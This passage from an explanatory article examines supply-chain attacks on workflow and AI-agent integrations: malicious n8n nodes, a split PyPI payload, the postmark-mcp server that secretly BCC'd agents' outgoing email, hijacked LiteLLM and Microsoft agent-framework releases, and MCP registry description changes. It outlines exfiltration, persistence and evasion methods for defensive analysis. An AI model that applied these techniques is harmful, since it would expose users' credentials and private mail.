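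The package puts credentials in the workflow's output, where they help only someone who can already see the results. This suggests that its author may have already had access to an n8n instance, with or without permission, and used npm as a convenient way to deliver code that would get them into the cloud account behind it. If so, the package was meant for that instance rather than for strangers.

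The public evidence doesn't settle whether the publisher in this case intended to harm the people who installed the package. OSV judges packages by what their code does, which is more useful to an n8n owner than judging by intent, because cloud credentials in a saved log are exposed whatever the author intended. OSV's *MAL-2026-10503* likewise lists `n8n-nodes-rce-poc` as malicious, even though its name suggests a proof of concept. However, the number of OSV entries is a poor estimate of how many thieves are targeting n8n users, since some of the packages may have been published by researchers or by intruders attacking a single company.

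### A working mail reader on PyPI

Someone could catch most of the n8n packages by opening them and finding an empty node or a strange request. The packages in a campaign on PyPI were much harder to detect. *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports research by the security company Island on eight packages published in four waves since 25 September 2026. One of them, `mailreader`, is a working library for reading email. A developer writing an MCP server to connect a model to a mailbox might well choose it.

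The author split the attack between `mailreader` and a second package, `confext`, published from a different account. `mailreader` holds the harmful data, disguised as a settings file, and `confext` holds the code that activates it. A scanner that examines either package alone finds nothing conclusive. If PyPI removes one, the author can pair the other with a new package.

The harmful code is also encrypted, and it is decrypted only if the program has loaded a popular Python library for making web requests. Many real applications load that library, but a scanner testing `mailreader` by itself usually does not. Once decrypted, the malware sets itself to run whenever Python starts, even after the user uninstalls the package. It then fetches further instructions from a web page that the operator can rewrite. An earlier wave installed a program for controlling the victim's computer remotely.

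Reading the code before installation would therefore have helped less here than with the fake Google Ads node. A reviewer would have had to examine both packages together and understand what the settings file was for. Even then, they could not have known what instructions the operator would later put on the web page.

### MALFEX and missing advisories

The press reported Island's findings about ten weeks after that campaign began. MALFEX, a campaign on npm, lasted much longer. Its eight malicious packages date from August 2023 onwards, according to *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026). The security company CloudSEK uncovered the campaign, according to *MALFEX npm Attack Spreads Windows RAT, Steals Discord and Browser Data* (Ahmed, 30 September 2026).

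Researchers at the security companies CloudSEK and Checkmarx attribute MALFEX to one person, who appears to have published 12 packages. According to The Hacker News' *Eight Malicious npm Packages Downloaded 40,767 Times Deliver Overlord RAT and Stealer* (2026), the packages targeted Windows computers. Some let their publisher control the machine remotely, and others delivered a program that stole browser data, Discord and Telegram accounts, and cryptocurrency wallets. The packages came from the same registry that n8n's community nodes use, though none was named as an n8n node.

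One package, `function-flag`, accounts for 37,419 of the 40,767 downloads. Its author first published it in July 2024, about 26 months before CloudSEK's findings came out. That averages roughly 320 downloads a week, and mirrors and scanners could explain many of them. Another package, `function-color`, contained no harmful code of its own but listed `function-flag` as a dependency. npm installs a package's dependencies along with it, so a user could get the malware without installing `function-flag` directly.

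After the campaign became public, The Hacker News found three of the eight packages still available on 7 October, including `function-flag`. Later that month, The Hacker News' *MALFEX npm Package 'imgdecode' Hides Shellcode Loader in Windows Native Addon* (2026) described another MALFEX-linked package, which hid its harmful code in a Windows component.

Some of the eight packages also had no security advisory, according to eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026). An advisory is a formal notice in a database such as OSV. Many automated tools check installed packages against these notices, and a tool that relies on them gives no warning about a package that has none. The same problem affected n8n users in January, when tools that relied on OSV would not have warned them about the package with 77 versions until the 27th, even though Endor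 Labs had identified it on the 9th.

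## Integrations that change after users have adopted them

Most people decide whether to trust an integration once, when they install it. The shop's owner might read the code of version 1.4 of the courier node, find nothing wrong and give it the courier's API key. If the owner updates the node in n8n three months later, version 1.5 runs with the same key, and the owner doesn't have to review the new code or approve the credential again.

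The operator of a remote MCP server can change it without users installing an update, and can also rewrite the descriptions that the model uses to choose its tools. An agent may then behave differently even though its owner has changed nothing.

### The postmark-mcp package

Postmark is a service that businesses use to send receipts, password resets and other email. In 2025 it had an MCP server on GitHub with four tools. According to Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025), the tools sent email with or without a template, listed the templates and fetched delivery statistics.

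A developer with the npm account `phanpak` copied the code for Postmark's MCP server from GitHub and published it on npm under the same name, `postmark-mcp`. Postmark had not published the server on npm itself. The early versions worked as intended, but version 1.0.16 added one line that put an extra address in the BCC field of outgoing email. The security company Koi, whose scanner flagged the change, found that the address was at a domain that looked like one of the developer's side projects.

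When an agent used the altered package, the model supplied a recipient, a subject and a text. The server added the hidden address and passed the message to Postmark with the user's access token. Postmark delivered both copies, and the server returned a success message that mentioned only the intended recipient. That recipient could not see the extra address, because mail programs hide BCC addresses from recipients. The best place to find it was the sender's email logs, which Postmark told users to check.

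Koi's statement that the postmark-mcp package copied every email is slightly too broad for at least one version. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) reproduces the code of version 1.0.18, in which the plain send tool adds the hidden address but the template tool does not. A business that sent password resets only through templates would not have leaked them through that version.

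Postmark said it "had absolutely nothing to do with this package", but a user who looked up the author named in the package's code could have concluded otherwise. Snyk found the name, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* identifies that person as the Postmark employee who created the official server. The name was presumably copied along with the code.

### Two days, not months

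Koi's report gives the impression that the tool had been trusted for a long time before it turned malicious. It says developers recommended the tool to colleagues and used it daily for 15 versions, and warns that a tool "can be completely legitimate for months" before that happens. Techzine's *Malware in MCP server reveals fundamental security problem* went further and reported that the backdoor itself had forwarded email for months.

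The publication dates rule this out. The Hacker News (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September 2025 and version 1.0.16 to 17 September. Snyk's timeline gives the same dates and also puts version 1.0.18 on the 17th. A separate record from the security company ReversingLabs, *postmark-mcp v1.0.9*, lists that version as 14 days old in a copy from 29 September. This supports the 15 September date and means the developer reached 1.0.9 on about the first day. Koi gives no publication dates.

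The download figures also support this. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week, while The Hacker News counted 1,643 in total. At Koi's rate, the package would have reached that total in less than eight days.

By 25 September, when Koi published its findings, the package had gone from npm. It had been there for about ten days, and the harmful version for about eight. (Someone who waited a week before installing any new release could still have installed it, a day before the news came out.)

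The package was still brand new when it changed, although it had already gone through 15 harmless versions. Postmark said that the attacker "built trust over 15 versions", and Semgrep explained them as a way around developers' habit of avoiding brand-new packages. A developer can produce a high version number in two days, even though it can look like a long record of good service.

The short timetable also fits a planned theft better than it fits one of Koi's guesses, that an honest maintainer later gave in to temptation. It could also have been an accident. The line was in plain text and pointed to the developer's own domain, so they may have wanted copies of their own mail and published the wrong file. However, the developer did not reply to Koi or Infosecurity Magazine, and deleted the package after Koi got in touch.

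### The estimate of 300 organisations

Koi estimated that the change affected about 300 organisations. It started from 1,500 weekly downloads and assumed that "maybe 20%" were in active use. It also assumed that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day through the package, which gives 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. Koi called this guesswork. Infosecurity Magazine repeated the 300 but gave the starting figure as 15,000 users, which is ten times too high.

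Even 1,500 is a poor starting point, because mirrors and scanners also download every new version. If the developer published every number from 1.0.0 to 1.0.18, the package had about 86 downloads per version. The malicious n8n package with 77 versions had about 109 per version, though presumably few people chose to install it. Automatic downloads could therefore explain most of the total for `postmark-mcp`, and the number of affected organisations may be far below 300. Neither Koi nor Postmark names an affected organisation.

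### Why deletion left the package running

As with the fake Google Ads node, taking `postmark-mcp` off npm left installed copies in place. Those copies ran from the user's disk and sent mail through Postmark without contacting npm, so they kept working until users removed them.

Deletion may not even stop every new installation. According to npm's *numeric precision matters* (2014), dozens of servers outside npm's control copy a package as soon as it appears, and a company that installs from one of these copies may not notice that the original is gone. Deletion also left existing users without a corrected version to update to. Their first automatic warning probably came from a database of known threats. OSV's entry, *MAL-2025-47604*, appeared on 26 September 2025 and lists version 1.0.16 and everything after it.

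Uninstalling the package stops it from copying more emails but cannot recover those it has already copied. Snyk therefore advised users to replace their Postmark tokens and any passwords, keys or reset links in the emails. Postmark now publishes its own server on npm as `@activecampaign/postmark-mcp`. Only accounts authorised by the owner of the `@activecampaign` prefix can publish under it, which makes this kind of imitation harder.

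### How often registry entries change

The official MCP registry is a catalogue in which developers list their servers. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) compared 120 saved copies of it from 30 April to 28 July 2026. Over that period, the registry grew from 3,510 servers to 18,966, and 19,099 different server names appeared in it.

Bharti computed two hashes for each server in each copy. A hash is a short value computed from a text, and in practice any edit to the text changes it. One hash covered the whole entry, including details such as the version number, and the other covered only the description, which the registry limits to 100 characters. Bharti then took the servers present on a given day and counted how many changed at least once within 30, 60 and 89 days.

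| Time since the first look | Any part of the entry had changed | The description had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 11.9% | 3.3% |
| 60 days | 16.3% | 5.5% |
| 89 days | 19.1% | 6.9% |

The 30-day figure for whole entries is the best supported, because three separate periods gave similar results (11.4%, 11.9% and 12.3%). The 89-day figures come from nine overlapping periods that all began while the registry was small.

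These rates are much lower than they would be if changes were spread randomly across servers, because the same servers kept changing. Among the 18,748 servers that Bharti could follow for long enough, 75.2% never changed, and the 5% that changed most often produced 61.2% of the changes. On a typical day, about 1.47% of entries changed. If every change had fallen on a random server, 35.8% of entries would have changed within 30 days and 73.1% within 89.

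Entries for new MCP servers changed most often. Among servers that Bharti could follow from their first week to their tenth, the rate fell from 20.2 to 6.9 changes per 1,000 servers per day. An owner who adopts a server soon after it appears can therefore expect its entry to change sooner than an older server's.

A server's name can also disappear from the registry and come back, which matters to anyone who approves servers by name. Bharti recorded 778 returns. The entry had changed in 43 of them, including the description in 12. Most of the disappearances were probably brief technical faults, and the data can't show whether any name had passed to a new owner.

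### Rechecking the entries that change most

Since a few servers account for most of the changes, an auditor with little time might recheck only those that have changed before. To test this, Bharti ranked servers by their changes in the first 44 or 60 days, selected the top 5%, and looked at which servers changed afterwards.

The selection included 26% to 29% of the known servers whose entries later changed, and 19% to 22% of those whose descriptions changed. A random selection of the same size would include about 5%, so the ranking is better than chance, but it still misses about four in five of the known servers whose descriptions change.

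However, most servers have no history of changes to rank. After the first 44 days, only 613 of 12,193 servers had ever changed their description, and auditing 5% of servers would cover 609. An auditor who checked more than that would have to choose the rest from servers with identical records of no changes. About half of the servers that later changed their descriptions were new arrivals, which no ranking of past behaviour could include. Counting those, the top 5% included only about one in ten of the servers that later changed their descriptions.

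Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its fingerprint changes, and rechecking the whole registry at regular intervals. Near the end of the study, about 39 fingerprints changed each day. Rechecking the whole registry would take about 2,700 checks a day if done weekly, or about 630 if done monthly. Bharti runs a commercial scanner that does this kind of work and so has an interest in the advice, but most of the data behind it is public.

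The study covers what developers wrote in the registry, which may change independently of the tools themselves. Someone can add a hidden BCC line to a server's code without changing its description, and a developer can reword a description without touching the code. Some of the 75.2% of servers with unchanged entries may therefore have had code changes every week. The study has no comparable figures for live tools, where an attacker would make a harmful change.

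### Which platforms check updates

n8n approves individual versions of a community node. According to n8n's *Community Packages*, an instance with unverified packages switched off can install, or update to, only versions that n8n has verified. *verdaccio-plugin-community-nodes*, an add-on for companies that run a private package registry, works on the same basis: it asks n8n's service which versions of a node are allowed and hides the others. If a verified node's author published a version like `postmark-mcp` 1.0.16, these instances could not install it until n8n had approved it.

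n8n's *Verification guidelines* list the requirements for a node but don't explain whether a reviewer reads an update in full, reads only the changes or relies on an automatic scan. They do prohibit verified nodes from depending on outside packages, a common source of unexpected changes, so another developer's update can't alter what a verified node does.

The limit on versions applies only while unverified packages are disabled, which is the default from n8n 3.0. An owner who enables them again to keep one unverified node, as the shop might for its courier node, appears to lift the limit for every other community node. The update button then offers the latest version, whether or not n8n has reviewed it.

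n8n's practice is no guide to Zapier, Make, Dify or the directories of connectors for AI assistants. Owners should ask each of them whether approval covers a single version or every later one, and what a repeat review includes. Make's review of community apps, as the company described it in 2023, involved no source code. Repeating that review for each update would not have caught one added line.

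Because Zapier and Make run integrations on their own servers, they can move customers to a new version automatically, so a bad update could spread quickly. They can also withdraw a bad update from every workflow at once, which npm could not do with `postmark-mcp`.

### How much an old review is worth

An owner can check whether the code has changed since the review by comparing fingerprints of the reviewed and current packages. If they match, the review still applies to the code. But unchanged code may do something new if it takes instructions from outside, as the malware in `mailreader` did from a web page that its operator could rewrite.

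Once an integration's code changes, an earlier review is indirect evidence about the new version. Most of the code is probably the same, and an author who has passed a review is more likely to be competent and honest than a random author. It is therefore reasonable to prefer a node with a good record over one with none. Most software updates are harmless, and `postmark-mcp` became well known partly because it was unusual.

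But neither kind of evidence would have helped its users. Snyk found only one notable difference between versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18, so someone who had reviewed only the earlier version would have seen almost all of the later code but missed the change that made it unsafe. The developer's background would also have reassured a reviewer. Koi found that the developer was a software engineer who used their real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects. The npm account also held 31 other packages.

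A review of an earlier version protects users least against an author who plans to add malicious code later. That author has every reason to submit a clean first version, which even a perfect reviewer would approve. The review protects better against carelessness, because a developer who handled passwords safely in one version will probably do so in the next.

A review with a recent date may not apply to the current version. Bharti checked 18,543 verdicts from the commercial scanner and found that 747 applied to descriptions no longer in the registry. In 368 cases, the developer had changed the text after the scan. In the other 379, the scanner had used an old copy of the registry, so the text was already out of date when it was scanned.

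## Trusted projects whose releases were hijacked

Suppose the courier publishes its own n8n node, and the shop's owner installs it instead of the stranger's. This is an official integration, meaning one published by the platform or by the company whose service it connects to. The courier already handles the shop's parcels and has no obvious reason to steal from a customer, so the common advice to choose official integrations over community ones seems sound.

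The advice protects the owner from dishonest publishers. It helps less against a hijacked release, which is a harmful version of an honest project, published by someone who has taken over the project's accounts or build system. Such a release has the right name and comes from the right account, so even a user who checks the publisher will still install it. Between November 2025 and November 2026, attackers hijacked packages from Zapier, Microsoft and LiteLLM, a widely used language-model library.

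### Zapier and the Shai-Hulud worm

Companies can build Zapier integrations for their services with Zapier's own npm packages. One, `zapier-platform-cli`, runs on the developer's computer, and another, `zapier-platform-core`, becomes part of the finished integration. On 24 November 2025, harmful versions of both appeared on npm. In *Shai Hulud Launches Second Supply-Chain Attack*, a post for the security company Aikido, Eriksen lists them among 492 infected packages with a combined 132 million monthly downloads. Sixteen of the packages have Zapier in their names. Others came from the software companies Postman and PostHog, and from AsyncAPI, an open-source project.

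The harmful code was a worm, a program that copies itself from one victim to the next, so no human attacker had to break into each of these projects separately. Its creators named it Shai-Hulud, after the sandworms in *Dune*. A worm can spread through a package registry because the people who publish packages also install other people's. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm ran before the installation had finished. It searched the computer for passwords, API keys and tokens, and posted what it found in a public GitHub repository. If it found a token for publishing on npm, it added itself to the developer's own packages and released them as new versions. It then spread in the same way to other developers who installed those versions.

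An earlier wave in September 2025 had infected up to 20 packages at a time, and the November version raised the limit to 100. It was also more destructive, deleting the files in the user's home directory if it couldn't log in to either GitHub or npm. Eriksen counted about 26,300 repositories of stolen data. The number of victims may differ, since one infected computer could have created more than one repository. Because the repositories were public, anyone who found one could use the secrets in it.

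The attackers also made a mistake that slowed the worm. Some infected packages contained the small program that starts the worm but not the worm itself, so they could not spread it.

Aikido detected the first infected packages, which were mostly AsyncAPI's, at 3:16 UTC. Zapier says it learned of the changes to its own packages at 5:50. It had removed the core platform packages by 10:30 and marked the rest as deprecated by 14:03. Its incident page does not explain how the attacker was able to publish the altered packages.

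Zapier told its ordinary users that they didn't need to do anything. Only three versions of the core library (18.0.2 to 18.0.4) were harmful, and the company reported that it had "not seen any integrations using the affected versions" despite continued monitoring. Zapier could check this because it hosts the integrations and records which version of the library each one uses. People who only build Zaps never install these packages, so the hijack probably had no direct effect on them.

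The statement gives much less detail about the developers who write integrations. The worm stole secrets from any computer it ran on, so a developer at one of Zapier's partner companies could have had passwords stolen without uploading anything to Zapier. Zapier told partners who had uploaded a new version with the affected packages to replace their secrets and private keys. The statement does not include how many developers installed the packages, or whether anyone later misused a partner's stolen keys.

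Microsoft (2026) identified a new compromise of AsyncAPI's npm packages on 14 July 2026, less than eight months after the worm hit the project. This time the harmful code ran when a program loaded the package, so npm 12's block on installation scripts would not stop it.

### n8n packages on the worm's list

Eriksen's list also includes three n8n community packages, `@hapheus/n8n-nodes-pgp`, `n8n-nodes-tmdb` and `n8n-nodes-viral-app`, but none of n8n's own. The three authors were probably victims themselves, since the worm spread by using publishers' stolen tokens. The fake Google Ads node is different because its author wrote it to steal.

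Owners who had installed one of these nodes before the attack were safe as long as they didn't update it, because n8n fetches a new release only when someone asks for one. For anyone who installed or updated a node while its harmful version was on npm, the outcome would have depended on whether npm ran installation scripts on their server. Eriksen does not give download figures for individual packages or name any n8n user who lost credentials.

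The list also includes software that connects models to tools, such as Postman's MCP server, a Zapier package called `@zapier/mcp-integration`, and several packages from the `mcp-use` family. A workflow owner who avoided community nodes and used only official MCP software could therefore still have been exposed to the worm.

Three infected packages are a tiny share of n8n's thousands of community packages. Most community nodes have separate authors, but a company's packages often share publishing accounts, so one stolen token can be enough to infect them all. Zapier's sixteen infected packages therefore don't show that official packages are more likely to be infected.

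### LiteLLM and the security scanner

LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets a program use language models from many providers through one interface. It also comes as a gateway, a server that can handle all the model requests from a company's programs. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), harmful versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 were available on PyPI from 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026. PyPI quarantined them about 40 minutes later, which stopped further downloads.

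LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, an open-source security scanner that its build system ran automatically. Attackers had altered Trivy to steal secrets from the build systems that used it. Microsoft found that the altered scanner then deleted its temporary files and ran its normal scan, so operators saw only the expected results.

The attacker apparently used credentials stolen this way to upload the two harmful versions straight to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's normal release process. LiteLLM believes the theft is linked to Trivy, a tool it used to make its releases safer, but it was still investigating when it published this account.

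LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 both collected environment variables, cloud credentials, database passwords and keys for logging in to other servers, then sent them to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's. The harmful code in version 1.82.7 was in the gateway. Version 1.82.8 added a `.pth` file, a settings file that Python reads whenever it starts and that can run code. The theft could therefore begin when any Python program started in the same environment, even one that didn't use LiteLLM.

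The attacker's error helped expose the second version. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the `.pth` file started a new copy of Python, which read the file and started another, and so on until the machine crashed. An engineer at FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research tools, investigated the crash with the help of Claude Code and traced it to LiteLLM, and the company reported the package to PyPI.

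Someone used the LiteLLM owner's account to close the public GitHub report of the attack as "not planned", and hundreds of bots filled the discussion with spam. Users looking there for news that day would have had trouble finding any. FutureSearch concluded that the attacker had very probably taken full control of the maintainer's accounts.

The harmful versions did not affect customers of LiteLLM's hosted service, people who installed the library from its source code on GitHub, or users of the official Docker image, which bundles the gateway with everything it needs. LiteLLM explains that the image pins its dependencies, so it did not pick up the new releases from PyPI. The PyPI package was equally official and came from the same publisher, so pinning, rather than the publisher, protected the image's users.

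LiteLLM paused new releases, replaced its maintainers' credentials and hired Google's security company Mandiant to help investigate. It compared earlier releases (1.78.0 to 1.82.6) with the source code and found them clean. On 30 March it announced version 1.83.0, which came from a rebuilt release system.

### Running LiteLLM without installing it

A workflow owner may run LiteLLM without knowing it, as an indirect dependency, which is a package the installer fetches because another package needs it. LiteLLM warned that agent frameworks and MCP servers were among the software that could have installed the harmful versions this way.

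When FutureSearch's crash occurred, for example, the company was running an MCP plugin in Cursor, a code editor with built-in language models. The plugin depended on LiteLLM, perhaps through another package, and evidently accepted new versions of it. The installer fetched version 1.82.8, which had appeared at 10:52 UTC and was available for about half an hour, and its malware began to run when Python started.

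FutureSearch also uses LiteLLM deliberately in its own product, so its engineers knew the library well. But checking the product's version would not have revealed the separate copy that the plugin had brought in.

The same could happen to the shop. Suppose its owner connects the agent node to an MCP server that summarises parcel histories. The server is a Python program on the same machine as n8n, and it uses LiteLLM to call a language model. n8n shows the owner the server's tools but not the packages it uses. LiteLLM doesn't appear in n8n's list of installed community nodes either, because the MCP server isn't a node.

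If the owner had set up this server during those 40 minutes without pinning LiteLLM to a specific version, the malware could have read whatever the server's account could read. If that account also ran n8n, this would have included the encryption key and possibly the database with all four credentials. Running the MCP server in its own container would have limited the theft mainly to the server's own secrets. If another company had hosted the server, the shop's n8n machine would have been safe, but the owner would have had no list of packages to check and would have depended on the host to disclose the theft.

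n8n's ban on outside dependencies closes this route for verified community nodes. It doesn't cover MCP servers, and official software can have plenty of indirect dependencies of its own. In this respect a verified node by an unknown author may carry less risk than a famous company's toolkit.

### Microsoft's agent-framework

Microsoft's Agent Framework is an open-source toolkit for building AI agents. Its main Python package, `agent-framework`, is a meta-package that mostly installs the toolkit's other packages. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), a report for the security company Wiz, puts the package's downloads at about 41,000 a week.

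On 17 November 2026 someone published two harmful versions of it on PyPI. Cornelißen (2026), in *agent-framework auf PyPI kompromittiert*, gives the following times, which come from the security company StepSecurity:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:35 | The attacker publishes version 1.26.1 |
| 21:06 | PyPI quarantines it |
| 21:08 | The attacker publishes version 1.26.2 |
| 21:16 | PyPI quarantines it |

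By these figures, users could install one of the two versions for about 39 minutes in total. The second upload came two minutes after PyPI blocked the first. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* points out that removing the first release did not stop the attacker from publishing another.

Like the second LiteLLM version, both releases used a `.pth` file, so the malware ran whenever Python started, even if no program used Agent Framework. It collected environment variables with words such as "TOKEN" or "PASSWORD" in their names, along with dozens of files that commonly hold credentials. It also searched up to 300 other running processes for secrets. If an affected Python project shared a machine and a user account with n8n, the malware could have exposed passwords from n8n's environment variables, though it mainly targeted build systems and Microsoft's Azure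 cloud.

Applications kept working normally because the harmful releases still installed the genuine version of the toolkit's core package. The malware's files had names that suggested routine diagnostics. Read found no matching release on GitHub, which Microsoft's usual process would have created, and the attacker had uploaded only one of the two file types that Microsoft normally publishes together. This suggests that the attacker built the package elsewhere and uploaded it directly. Such clues can be absent if an attacker controls the build system, and some hijacked packages have even had valid provenance statements.

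The risk extended beyond people who installed the package by hand. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* explains that a project could receive a harmful version if it accepted any release from 1.26 onwards. Build systems faced the greatest danger because many install fresh copies of their packages for each job, and a job often has access to the company's cloud accounts.

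No one has published the number of installations. At its average rate, the package would have been downloaded about 160 times in 39 minutes, but many of those downloads would have been of older versions, or made by mirrors or security scanners. The malware sent stolen data to a free public service for testing web requests, and Wiz confirmed that the service captured at most 50 requests. One machine could have sent several, because the malware ran again whenever Python restarted. Fewer than 50 organisations may therefore have lost data to the attacker, though a single request could contain the keys to a company's entire cloud account.

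According to KBY Technologies, the security company JFrog found that one of the malware's requests for a new Azure token was malformed and would have failed. But the malware could still have stolen a token that the build system had already placed in an environment variable.

Taylor (2026), an architect at Microsoft, says in *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update* that versions 1.26.0 and earlier were safe. The attack did not affect the toolkit's other Python packages, its .NET version or Semantic Kernel, an older Microsoft toolkit. Taylor advises anyone who installed a harmful version to replace every credential the machine could access and rebuild the machine from a clean copy. Returning to an earlier version is not enough. According to JFrog, even the package's usual uninstall command starts Python, which runs the malware again.

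### The missing explanation

Microsoft has not publicly explained how the attacker was able to publish under its name. Taylor said in a statement on 25 November that the uploads were unauthorised and the harmful code was never in the GitHub repository, but gave no cause. Microsoft had taken the repository offline as a precaution, and Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026), published on 1 December, reports no date for its return.

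The technology news site The Register suggested that someone had gained access to an administrator's account in Microsoft's GitHub organisation. Neither Microsoft nor the security researchers have confirmed this. A stolen PyPI token would explain the signs of a direct upload equally well, and an attacker with one would not need to change anything on GitHub.

Microsoft had already lost control of another official package in this way. SafeDep's *Malicious durabletask on PyPI* describes three harmful versions of `durabletask` that attackers published on 19 May 2026 using a stolen PyPI token. The package is Microsoft's toolkit for running long, multi-step processes on Azure and has over 400,000 downloads a month, according to StepSecurity. StepSecurity also reports that the compromised contributor's account was involved in a second incident in June, in which harmful code could run as soon as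 a developer opened a project's folder in an editor.

Read has not linked the `durabletask` theft to the one in November, and the two may have had different causes. But attackers published harmful versions of Microsoft's official packages twice in six months, even though Microsoft has far more money and security staff than the developer of a typical n8n node.

### What choosing official integrations reduces

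Using official integrations therefore does not remove the risk. Attackers changed packages published by Zapier, LiteLLM and Microsoft themselves, so every harmful release would have passed a check of the publisher's identity.

Choosing a known publisher does protect users from some of the other attacks. An owner who used only n8n's built-in Google Ads node would not have given credentials to the fake one. Someone who accepted only software published by Postmark would not have installed `postmark-mcp`. These attacks involved imitation or dishonesty, and a known publisher would risk its business and reputation by behaving that way.

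Built-in integrations also reduce the number of people whose accounts an owner must rely on. The shop already has to trust n8n to run the whole workflow, so n8n's own Gmail node adds no new publisher. A node from the courier adds one, even though it is official. After Axios was hijacked in March 2026, Microsoft (2026) said the attack had not affected Azure Pipelines customers who used Microsoft's machines and ran only the build service's built-in tasks. Customers of the same service who had added outside code may have been exposed if their builds downloaded the harmful Axios versions.

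Large publishers also tend to respond to attacks faster. Many security companies watch their packages, and Wiz published its analysis of `agent-framework` less than 90 minutes after the first harmful upload. Zapier, LiteLLM and Microsoft all told users which versions to look for and what to do next. The malicious package `function-flag`, by contrast, was on npm for about 26 months before CloudSEK published its findings. Some of this difference may arise because obscure packages get less scrutiny, so a hijack of one can go unnoticed and be left out of the comparison.

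An official package's popularity makes its publisher's accounts more valuable to attackers than those of a hobbyist with 20 users, because a hijacked release can reach thousands of build systems within an hour. No public study compares how often attackers hijack official and community integrations, so it isn't known which kind is safer in this respect.

The courier's own node is still a better choice for the shop than the stranger's, but on self-hosted n8n it would have the same access as any other community package. Someone who hijacked the courier's npm account could use it to reach the shop's mailbox and customer database, neither of which the courier needs to deliver a parcel.

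## What marketplace review and signed builds establish

An owner who worries about hijacked packages may look for signs that someone has checked a node. n8n puts a shield icon beside its verified nodes, npm puts a green tick beside some package versions, and several connector directories review what they list. These marks rest on different checks, and "vetted" can refer to any of four questions:

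- Who published the package?
- Did it come from the source code it points to?
- Has a person or a program examined that code?
- Does the access it asks for fit its purpose?

A package can pass one check and fail another. The harmful versions of Microsoft's `agent-framework` appeared under the right name, but no release on GitHub matched them. The fake Google Ads node requested roughly the access its label suggested, but its code then stole the credential.

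| Check | Publisher | Match with source | Code examined | Access fits purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| npm and GitHub accounts match | Links two accounts | No | No | No |
| Public repository | No | No | Lets others read it | No |
| Provenance statement | Names a repository, not a person | Usually | No | No |
| Automated scan | No | No | For known patterns | For a few banned functions |
| Human review | Sometimes | Only if the reviewer compares them | For the version reviewed | If the reviewer asks |

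### n8n's rules for verified nodes

n8n's guidelines answer the question about the publisher by comparing accounts. The package's npm page must link to the expected GitHub repository, and the author or maintainer must be the same in both places. This would expose a copy like `postmark-mcp` if it linked to the real company's repository. It doesn't establish anyone's legal identity, since one person can open both accounts under any name.

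The repository must also be public and have working links, documentation and an MIT licence. Outsiders can then read the code, although nothing guarantees that anyone will.

A verified node can't have run-time dependencies, so a reviewer has only one package to read, and splitting malware between `mailreader` and `confext` would fail. The rule doesn't cover the tools that build the package. A hijacked build tool could add code to the finished node without appearing among the node's run-time dependencies.

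A verified node's code also may not read environment variables, or read or write files. It must get all its data from the fields that the user fills in. `n8n-nodes-security-test-poc`, which collected cloud credentials from environment variables, would break this rule, and so would a node that opened n8n's encryption key file. But the rule is a condition of approval, and n8n doesn't enforce it while the node runs. A verified node has the same access as any other community node, so its users rely on the review to have found any code that misuses that access.

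The guidelines don't limit which internet addresses a node may contact. A courier node could send a copy of every parcel query to a second server without breaking any written rule, though a careful reviewer would presumably object.

Two further requirements come closest to testing whether a node's access fits its purpose. Each package should connect to one outside service, and a new node must not duplicate an existing one. The fake Google Ads node would have failed immediately because n8n already has a Google Ads node. A courier node that also requested a Gmail login would stand out because it would connect to two services.

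The automated scan is a linter, a program that checks source code against a list of rules without running it. According to n8n's *Node linter*, the linter examines the files that define nodes and credentials, as well as the package's description file, and fixes some problems automatically. Authors can run the scan before they submit a package, which saves honest authors time but also lets an attacker revise a package until it passes.

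AlternativeTo reported at the launch in May 2025 that n8n also reviews verified nodes manually for quality and security. n8n itself says it "inspects some nodes", which leaves the depth of the inspection unclear. A node's absence from the catalogue isn't evidence of a security problem. *Submit community nodes* allows n8n to reject a node because it competes with a paid feature, and the guidelines also exclude nodes that only control the flow of a workflow.

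n8n appears to carry the result of the review through to installation with a checksum, a fingerprint of the approved package. In a post on n8n's forum, eric-burel, in *Self-hosted community edition*, quoted code from version 2.8.4 that looks up a stored checksum and refuses the package if there is none. The node in question was in fact verified, according to its maker, who passed on n8n's explanation that a cache had not updated. By then other users had recommended turning on unverified packages or installing the node by hand.

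Similarly, in *Firecrawl Install*, Saviotech reported a failed checksum for a web-scraping node, and another user suggested installing it through the settings page instead. A tampered package would also fail the checksum, but false alarms like these lead owners to work around the warning.

### Provenance for unverified nodes

n8n's verification guidelines announce that from 1 May 2026 authors must publish "**ALL** community nodes" through GitHub's build service with a provenance statement. Its submission page is narrower and applies the requirement to nodes that authors submit for verification.

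n8n can enforce the narrower version because it can reject submissions. It can't stop developers from publishing packages without provenance on npm, which accepts them. n8n could refuse to install those packages, but its installation instructions for self-hosted instances don't mention a provenance check, so the wider rule appears to be a request to authors of unverified nodes. n8n Cloud avoids the problem by not offering unverified nodes.

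Malicious n8n packages continued to appear after the deadline. OSV's *MAL-2026-10998* (2026), published on 22 July, describes `n8n-nodes-port-scanner`, which gives an outsider control of the machine as soon as a program loads the package. It also maps the private networks around the machine and sends the outsider the results. The entry does not record whether any of the three versions carried provenance, so it can't show whether the author complied with the rule.

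An attacker could easily have complied by opening a GitHub account, putting malicious code in a public repository and having GitHub build and sign the package. Full enforcement would give investigators a public record of the source, which might deter some thieves and speed up removal, but it would not stop a package that was malicious from its first release. Version 3.0's default of blocking unverified packages protects owners far more.

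### How provenance works

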